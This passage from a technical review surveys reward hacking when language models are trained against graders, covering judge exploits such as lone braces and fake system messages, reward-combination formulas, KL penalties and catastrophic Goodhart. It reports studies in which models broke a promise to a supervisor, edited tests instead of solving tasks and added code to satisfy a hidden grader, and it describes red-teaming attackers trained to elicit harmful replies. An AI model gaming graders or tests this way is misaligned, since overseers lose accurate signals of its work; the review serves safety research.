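Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, an unrealistically large share. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the other two measures pointed to different patterns. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs.

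Of the two judges from Huang and colleagues' work, the policy exploited the more exposed one more often, as expected. This was the more accurate judge, which accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the judge it came from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. It did not exploit another judge, xVerify, in any run. xVerify accepted each of the strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

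Blocking one pattern did not end the exploitation. In two repeat runs, a rule rejected the pattern that had dominated before, and a different one became dominant instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only the first pattern to become dominant. In six runs a second pattern followed, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

The third premise requires the policy to produce wrongly rewarded outputs often enough within the run, not just to be capable of producing one. Without planting, this policy's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all 14 patterns, and three control runs showed no exploitation. But the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed to bare openers without any planting.

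### Hard prompts

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Runs on problems it had solved five to seven times showed no exploitation, even of patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

Lyu and colleagues trace the difference to the way GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives the advantage

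√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

Early in training, the judges that training could exploit accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.87. They accepted about 63% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.72. An undeserved reward therefore pushes the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Training also makes a pattern less likely each time the judge rejects it, so on average the pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The judge accepts the brace in the example 60% of the time, which is far more often than it accepts the average answer to a hard problem and slightly less often than it accepts the average answer to an easy one. In one of the repeat runs, for instance, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system message, but the judge accepted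 it only 30% of the time, against 26% for the starting policy's answers overall, and it did not spread.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

### Fluent wrong answers

A rule can catch a lone brace but not a plausible mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

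In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly and then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

A policy already makes errors like this, so it doesn't have to discover them. At the start of training against that judge, about 77% of the smaller policy's answers were wrong, and the judge accepted 16% of those. In each step of 64 answers, about 8 were therefore wrong but rewarded, even though no errors had been planted.

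The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Wang set each acceptance threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Test accuracy at step 150 |
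|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was exploited less. Size predicted exploitation poorly across families, since the 7B OLMo judge ended up accepting more errors than the 3B Qwen judge. Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC correlated with less exploitation (a rank correlation of −0.69).

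Another theory is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against this theory, but the 12 combinations tested were too few to separate the effect of the ability gap from the effect of the judge's quality.

No judge raised a policy's average test accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to improve under the judges is weaker evidence against them.

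Accuracy seems to protect a judge in Wang's experiments, but the more accurate judge did worse in those of Lyu and colleagues. This is probably because both studies measured accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, which contain plenty of faulty arithmetic but almost no lone braces. Measured this way, accuracy reflects the errors that Wang's policies exploited but misses the ones that Lyu and colleagues planted.

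Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also found that when models trained on their own verdicts, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the resulting errors too, and a strict panel drawn from three families still accepted 55% of them.

Wang saw less transfer. Errors that fooled the two larger Qwen judges also partly fooled a Llama judge, but errors that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it. A held-out judge from a different family can therefore expose some exploitation, but it will miss errors that fool both judges.

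### From mathematics to safety

Lyu et al. and Wang both graded mathematics, where a simple program can compare the final answer with the correct one, so the researchers could count nearly every false positive. No such program exists for harm, and neither study measured how often a policy writes harmful answers that a safety classifier passes.

If the formula for hard prompts carries over, it suggests that attackers will exploit graders more readily than policies in safety training do. An attacker facing a robust target fails most of the time, so a single false alarm from the classifier can earn the largest advantage in its group. In safety training, once most answers in a group are high-scoring refusals, a harmful answer that the classifier misses scores no better than the others.

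The prediction is uncertain because the formula assumes that each answer either passes or fails. Safety classifiers often return probabilities instead, and dividing by the spread of the group's scores can turn a tiny difference between two nearly perfect scores into a large advantage.

### Reward-seeking

Lyu and colleagues measured propensity before training, but propensity changes during a run. In their main runs, the winning patterns were already being rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure before they counted as exploited. A policy could change much faster if it learned to infer what its grader rewards and wrote that directly, without first finding it by chance.

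Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this tendency, which they call *reward-seeking*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so a large difference in the copies' behavior indicates that the model adapts to the grader.

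Researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

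Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues compared this version with the original model on a harmless choice of coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one behaviour. If so, learning to exploit one error could make a policy more likely to exploit others, and an audit of the starting policy would underestimate the risk.

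Højmark and colleagues also include a transcript, chosen as an illustration, in which a model added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it. Random sampling would almost never produce that code.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Above all, the documents stated what the grader rewards, while a policy trained against a safety classifier would have to infer this from the task or its rewards. The experiments did not test whether a policy could infer errors the developers had missed.

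## Adding, multiplying and gating scores

A composite grade combines several scores into one number, and its formula determines how far a good score can make up for a bad one. Suppose a red-teaming attacker can write three kinds of prompt, and each prompt gets two scores from 0 to 1. The attack score *r* is a classifier's estimate of how harmful the target's reply is, and the fluency score *f* measures how much the prompt reads like ordinary language. The developers want prompts that ordinary users might type, so they prefer a fluent, strong attack to a weak one, and a weak one to gibberish.

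| Grade | Gibberish (*r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05) | Fluent but weak (*r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.9) | Fluent and strong (*r* = 0.7, *f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, *r* + 0.2*f* | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Sum, *r* + 0.5*f* | 0.925 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Sum, *r* + *f* | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Product, *r* × *f* | 0.045 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Gate: *r* if *f* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cap: *r* counts up to 0.6, plus 0.5*f* | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

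### Weighted sums

The weight in a sum sets how much of one score can make up for a loss in the other. With a weight of 0.2 on fluency, losing fluency lowers the grade so little that gibberish gets the highest grade. At 0.5, the strong attack gets the highest grade, but gibberish still scores above the weak attack, and early in training the policy may not yet write any strong attacks. If a group of eight prompts contains seven weak attacks and one piece of gibberish, GRPO gives the gibberish an advantage of about 2.5, however small its lead. The policy then learns to write gibberish and produces fewer of the fluent prompts that might have developed into strong attacks.

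In this example, a larger weight puts the three prompts in the right order if it is between about 0.71 and 4. Above 4, the weak attack scores higher than the strong one. But these limits depend on the prompts' scores, which developers don't know in advance and which change as the policy learns.

A sum still gives a signal when one term is zero. If every attack in a group fails, the fluency term still gives the prompts different scores, which helps a policy that writes badly. But the sum also rewards fluent text that attacks nothing. Under *r* + *f*, a perfectly fluent and harmless question scores 1.0, more than the gibberish.

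Adding a term to a sum also reduces the influence of the terms already there. This may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not blame the ratings alone.

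OpenAI did not publish the formula or the weights, but a sum of two scores shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary score and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary score alone. If developers keep the primary score's weight at 1 and add approval with any weight above 0.5, the flattering answer wins.

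Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The finished update also generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a small user trial, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. Multiplying scores or setting a threshold would not have solved this problem, because both methods need a score for the quality they protect.

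### Products and gates

When scores are multiplied, a very low score on one term keeps the product low even if the other is high. In the example, gibberish falls to 0.045, and its advantage in the group with seven weak attacks becomes about −2.5. A high score can still partly compensate for a low one, because doubling one score offsets halving the other. A clumsy prompt with an attack score of 0.9 and a fluency score of 0.3 earns 0.27, the same as the weak attack.

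If one term is zero for every output in a group, all the products are zero, so every advantage in GRPO is zero too. But suppose all eight prompts in a group are gibberish with a fluency of 0.05. Multiplying every attack score by 0.05 shrinks the differences between them, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores them. The gibberish with the highest attack score gets the same advantage as it would without the fluency term. Multiplying by fluency can therefore keep a policy from moving towards gibberish, but it does little to correct a policy that already writes only gibberish.

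A gate is stricter, because no attack score can make up for fluency below the threshold. Extra fluency above the threshold doesn't raise the score, so training doesn't push the policy to write more fluently than the threshold requires. A gate also gives no direction to a policy that is far below the threshold, because prompts with fluencies of 0.05 and 0.49 both score 0. Gates therefore work best against faults that are easy to detect and easy for the policy to avoid.

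Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, combined all three methods. The researchers, from Microsoft, trained an attacker and a defender (the target) in alternation with GRPO. GPT-4.1 judged each of the defender's replies from 0 to 10 on how well it served the attacker's goal (*a*), how harmful its content was (*c*) and how detailed it was (*d*). The attack reward was

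*a*(*c* + *d*) / 200.

A refusal or an off-topic reply has an *a* near zero and earns almost nothing, however long it is. But *c* and *d* are added, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A relevant and detailed reply with no harmful content (*a* = 10, *c* = 0, *d* = 10) earns 0.5, half the maximum. The paper says this is intended, because a reply must be "either harmful or detailed" as well as relevant. Multiplying all three scores would have given this reply zero. The defender's reward for answering harmless requests is the product *ad*/100, so a relevant answer without any detail earns zero.

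The attacker also received a reward for the prompt itself, equal to the prompt's score for faithfulness to the goal multiplied by the sum of its scores for following the assigned strategy and for coherence. The researchers standardised this reward and the attack reward separately within each group, as GRPO does with a single reward. They then added the two rather than multiplying them, with weights of 1 for the attack and 0.5 for the prompt. A good prompt can partly make up for a failed attack, which gives the attacker something to learn from early in training, when almost every attack fails.

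Standardising rewards before adding them preserves the influence of those that vary little. If prompt scores all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 while attack scores range from 0 to 1, differences in a plain sum come mostly from the attack scores, even if the two have equal weights. When the researchers replaced the method with a plain weighted sum, the success rate of one set of test attacks on the trained defender rose from 21.8% to 30.4%. This is weak evidence because each figure averages only three runs and the second has a standard deviation of 14.9 points.

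The judge's scores alone did not prevent two faults, so the researchers added a gate for each. In multi-turn conversations, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt to make the defender answer it. One rule set the prompt reward to zero when it found signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Another rule gave the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request were non-Latin, to stop it from evading the judge by switching language. Both rules check the form of the text, so an attacker could still answer the request in plain paragraphs.

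### Caps and transformed scores

A cap limits how much one term can contribute. In the table, counting the attack score only up to 0.6 removes the gibberish's lead over the strong attack on that term, and a weight of 0.5, which failed before, now gives the right order. Capping helps when very high scores are less trustworthy than moderately high ones. It doesn't lower the score of a harmless reply that the classifier rates at exactly 0.6.

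Smooth transformations have a similar effect without a sudden cutoff. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one for learned reward models. Such a model usually gives each answer a number *s*, trained so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The researchers call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score *s*_ref. Their transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

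*u* = log σ(*s* − *s*_ref).

The transformation uses a logarithm because of how training with a KL penalty works. When the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^*u*, so this choice of *u* multiplies it by the probability that the answer is good. Raw scores exaggerate small improvements. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of 10, compared with about 1.01 for transformed scores.

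The same transformation makes adding scores behave like a logical AND. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the probability that an answer is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities with one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed scores favour the balanced answer, which is good in both respects 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other.

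If *r* and *f* in the running example are probabilities of this kind, the sum of their logarithms ranks the three prompts in the same order as the product but gives a much stronger signal near zero. Raising the gibberish's fluency from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the product by only 0.045, but it increases the sum of logarithms by 0.69, whatever the attack score.

To test the method, the researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weights for the latter and keeping the best. A larger reward model that was not used in training judged whether the answers had improved in both respects. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the original model, including short distances, where the policy had barely begun to exploit the scores. Some of the gain must therefore have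 come from combining the scores better. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the smaller ones used in training, so it may have shared some of their errors.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reported a less favourable comparison. Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on a single reward model and tried several transformations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the model it started from. A policy no better than its starting point would win 50% of the time.

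| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| log σ(*s* − *s*_ref), from Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(*s* − *s*_ref), without the logarithm | 70.8% |

Clipping failed, probably because its limits were based on a running mean and so rose along with the scores. A fixed ceiling on the score helped in a separate test. The logarithmic reward has a ceiling but no floor, so a bad answer can receive an extremely low score. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have limits because extreme values disrupt the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Their method made less difference with GRPO, which has no such network.

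These results do not settle how to combine scores, because the experiment used only one score. Without the logarithm, adding two rewards no longer acts as an AND. Each reward σ(*s* − *s*_ref) is a plain probability, so a high one can make up for a low one, as in *r* + *f*.

### Constraints

A constraint holds one score above a threshold while training maximises another. The usual method is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. If *v*₀ is the average of the score to maximise, and *v*₁ is the average of a score that should reach the threshold θ₁, the policy maximises

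*v*₀ + μ₁(*v*₁ − θ₁).

The weight μ₁ grows while *v*₁ is below the threshold and shrinks towards zero once *v*₁ is above it. Developers choose the threshold, and training adjusts μ₁ until *v*₁ reaches it.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used this method to stop training from pushing imperfect scores too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement. When they maximised either score alone, this average rose until a turning point, which they call a *proxy point*, and then fell. The best pair of values when both scores were used together differed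 from the proxy points found separately, and worked better as thresholds.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both scores at their proxy points. Its weights could become negative, which pushed a score back down if it rose too far. This version did better than a fixed weighted sum tuned over the same number of runs, and it was more stable when trained for three times as long. A version that maximised the weighted sum with a ceiling on each score did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

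The method needs accurate thresholds. Setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse, and finding them requires some access to the true measure. For a safety classifier, people would have to label outputs during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the method to a single learned reward model, handles the uncertainty by repeating the search and using the most conservative point.

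Moskovitz and colleagues also note that their mathematical guarantee covers only the average over a run, while developers deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) provides a guarantee for the final policy. But that method also uses learned scores, which a policy can exploit to satisfy every threshold.

### Putting the unsafe score under a constraint

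*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) brought constraints to red-teaming. It builds on the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues, which maximised a weighted sum of an unsafe score, a fluency score and several rewards for variety. DiveR-CT turns the unsafe and fluency scores into constraints and maximises only the variety rewards, plus small terms that keep the policy random and close to its reference model. The researchers reason that the difference between unsafe scores of 0.83 and 0.96 means little, so an attacker should not give up variety for the higher score. Once the average unsafe score is above the threshold, training stops pushing the attacker to raise it.

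Attack success rates stayed close to the chosen thresholds. Against a chat version of GPT-2, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 produced success rates of 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%, as measured by the training classifier. The older method matched the highest rate with its default weight, but the researchers had to tune the weight to match the other two, and its prompts were less varied at all three levels. With the default weight, its success rate fell sharply against the more robust Llama models. A constraint adapts to a harder target because its weight keeps growing until the attacks succeed often enough. Turning the fluency penalty into a constraint barely changed the results.

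Some evidence suggests that the threshold reduced exploitation. The researchers rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training. At each of the three levels, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate on this classifier than the older method. The gap between the two classifiers also tended to widen as the target success rate rose. However, the main text and the appendix name different models as the second classifier, and no people labelled the replies.

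A threshold cannot correct a classifier that scores harmless replies as toxic. All six of the paper's sample DiveR-CT attacks on the Llama models drew replies that look harmless. In one, Llama 3 began a joke about a customer who orders 40 cups of French fries, and the classifier gave the reply a toxicity score of 0.94. A threshold removes the incentive to push that score to 0.99, but the joke still counts as a successful attack.

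The constraints also apply to a batch's average scores, not to each prompt. In the running example, suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A batch with 40% gibberish and 60% weak attacks has an average attack score of 0.54 and an average fluency of 0.56, so it satisfies both constraints even though none of its prompts satisfies both. A product or a gate would avoid this problem because both grade each prompt separately.

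Multiplying scores, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, has the opposite strengths. Each reply must be relevant to earn a reward, but a higher score from the judge always earns more, so training never stops optimizing against the judge. Their grade also had no term for variety, and their attackers settled into a narrow set of approaches, usually presenting the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The two methods can be combined by multiplying the scores for each reply and placing a constraint on the result.

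### Errors in the added terms

All these formulas depend on the auxiliary scores being right. Suppose the attacker finds a kind of gibberish that the fluency grader rates at 0.9 instead of 0.05. If its attack score is also 0.9, the gibberish beats the strong attack under every grade in the table. A product or a gate is no safer than a sum here, because both use the same inflated fluency score.

The curiosity-driven attacker's novelty reward had a flaw of this kind. It measured a new prompt's average distance from all earlier ones, using a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues show that repeating a prompt after *t* others lowers this average by at most about 2/*t*. After 10,000 prompts, that is a drop of at most about 0.0002. An attacker that finds one unusual prompt can therefore repeat it and keep earning the novelty reward, and the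 researchers saw their baseline attackers drift in a single direction in this way. DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, so 16 repetitions are enough to bring the reward close to its minimum. The distances still come from a learned model, so an attacker can earn the reward with prompts that are far apart in that model's representation but test the same weakness.

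## Keeping a model close to a reference model

The most common safeguard penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. Graders tend to be most reliable on the kind of text the reference model writes, so staying close to it should keep the policy away from the graders' worst errors. Unlike the auxiliary terms in a composite grade, this penalty does not add another judgement of quality that could be wrong.

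### The KL penalty

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For each output *y* that the policy π writes, take the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the policy than under the reference model, then average:

KL = average of log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)).

Training maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers estimate the penalty token by token from the two models' log-probabilities, while the grader's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

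If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) must have the same value for every output. Solving for π(*y*) gives the formula.

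### A sudden switch

Suppose the reference model writes a certain exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores 1 point more than anything else it writes. Under the ideal policy, the odds of the exploit against all other answers are about 10⁻⁶ × e^(1/β).

| β | Odds of the exploit | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 0.27 | 21% |
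| 0.06 | 17 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

The odds are even when e^(1/β) equals one million, which gives β = 1/13.8, or about 0.072. The same figure comes from comparing cost and gain. A policy that always writes the exploit has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) = 13.8, so it pays 13.8β to gain 1 point. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a model of this kind with any reference probability ε and any advantage γ. In the notation used here, their threshold is

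β = γ / log((1 − ε)/ε).

The switch is sudden because β sits inside an exponent. Halving β from 0.108 to 0.054 raises the exploit's share of answers from 1% to 99%. A developer who lowers β in steps to get more reward could find nothing wrong at one setting and then get a useless model at the next. An exploit a thousand times rarer still takes over at a β of 0.048, so rarity gives limited protection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar condition for when one problem-solving strategy crowds out all the others.

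These figures describe the best possible policy, which a real run may not reach because it may never sample such a rare exploit. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group before the penalty applies, so a β of 0.1 in GRPO is not equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the table.

### Rare outputs with extreme scores

An output that stays rare can still dominate the average reward if its score is extreme enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when this makes a KL penalty fail. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the output's true value and *X* is the grader's error. The result depends on how quickly large values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−*tx*), and *light-tailed* otherwise. Financial returns are a standard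 example of heavy tails, while the bell curve has light tails.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by picking a very high score *t* and raising the probability of exceeding it to *c*/*t*. This raises the average reward by at least about *c*, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

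Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy can then gain 100 points on average by scoring above a million once in 10,000 answers, with a KL divergence of only 0.003. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−*t*), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 100.

This policy almost always answers as the reference model would. When the true value is light-tailed and the extreme scores come from error, the policy's average true value is therefore no higher than the reference model's, despite the enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them.

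With light tails, a limit on the KL divergence limits the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value also has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, the ideal policy's true value grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. They suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall during training even though reward models appear to have light tails.

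To measure those tails, they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling reveals little about extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster variant of GCG. The best string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and they measured the whole reward, not the error in it.

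### Bounded scores

A safety classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so it has no tail, and catastrophic Goodhart in this strict sense cannot occur. The bound also limits the sudden switch. No output can score more than 1 point above another, so the ideal policy cannot make any output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. This limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

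Many classifiers first compute an unbounded number, the logit, and then convert it to a probability *p*. The logit equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose one answer has a 0.99 probability of being safe and another 0.999999. With β = 0.1, a reward based on the probability favours the second answer by a factor of 1.1. A reward based on the logit favours it by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, although both answers count as almost certainly safe.

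The bound has to apply to each score. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the average reward makes the problem worse, because past some point the policy gains more by reducing the KL divergence than by raising the reward. Bounding can also introduce error when extremes matter. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

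### Tests of the penalty

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves the gold score, their measure of true reward, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They varied the penalty and plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping the run early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off for all their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on training settings.

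Several experiments also found little benefit from a KL penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against LLM judges without a KL penalty by default, because they had not seen it improve performance. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 slowed the collapse without preventing it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made only a marginal difference to models searching for loopholes in simulated rules.

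Other results are much more favourable. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise online posts, and an LLM compared its summaries with human-written ones. The model won 25.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 40.2% after training with a KL penalty and 7.2% after training without one.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty with a grader that training can exploit and with one that is much harder to exploit. They trained two models on school mathematics. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

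| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | LLM judge, 0.5B model | LLM judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this in the larger model, but gradient regularisation did better in every reported comparison. It penalises steep changes in the reward as the policy's parameters change, on the theory that exploits tend to lie on narrow peaks in the reward, and it lets the policy move far from its starting point. The results for the larger model appear to come from single runs.

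Large improvements like these are compatible with Gao and colleagues' account, because stopping an unpenalised run early might have achieved them too. In a more direct test, Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of chat model against learned reward models and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. The penalty still helped at every size, raising the largest model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. However, they tuned the penalty's strength, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well, and they did not compare policies at equal distances from the reference model.

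Researchers have tried replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, these *reference resets* beat a fixed reference in three of four models, and in one model they beat every fixed penalty weight tried. In theory, training with several resets has the same ideal solution as training with a single, weaker penalty. The gain must therefore come from the path training takes, and distance from the reference model does not by itself determine the true reward.

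### Chi-squared divergence

The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so its cost grows slowly as the policy favours a rare output more strongly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) − 1).

Suppose a reference model gives an exploit as its answer one time in a million. If the trained policy gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 nats and the χ² divergence is about 100. If the policy gives only the exploit, the KL divergence is about 13.8 nats and the χ² divergence is about a million.

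Their argument for χ² is a guarantee. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference model's outputs, and measure each gain in standard deviations on those outputs. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*ρ*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *ρ*²) χ²)).

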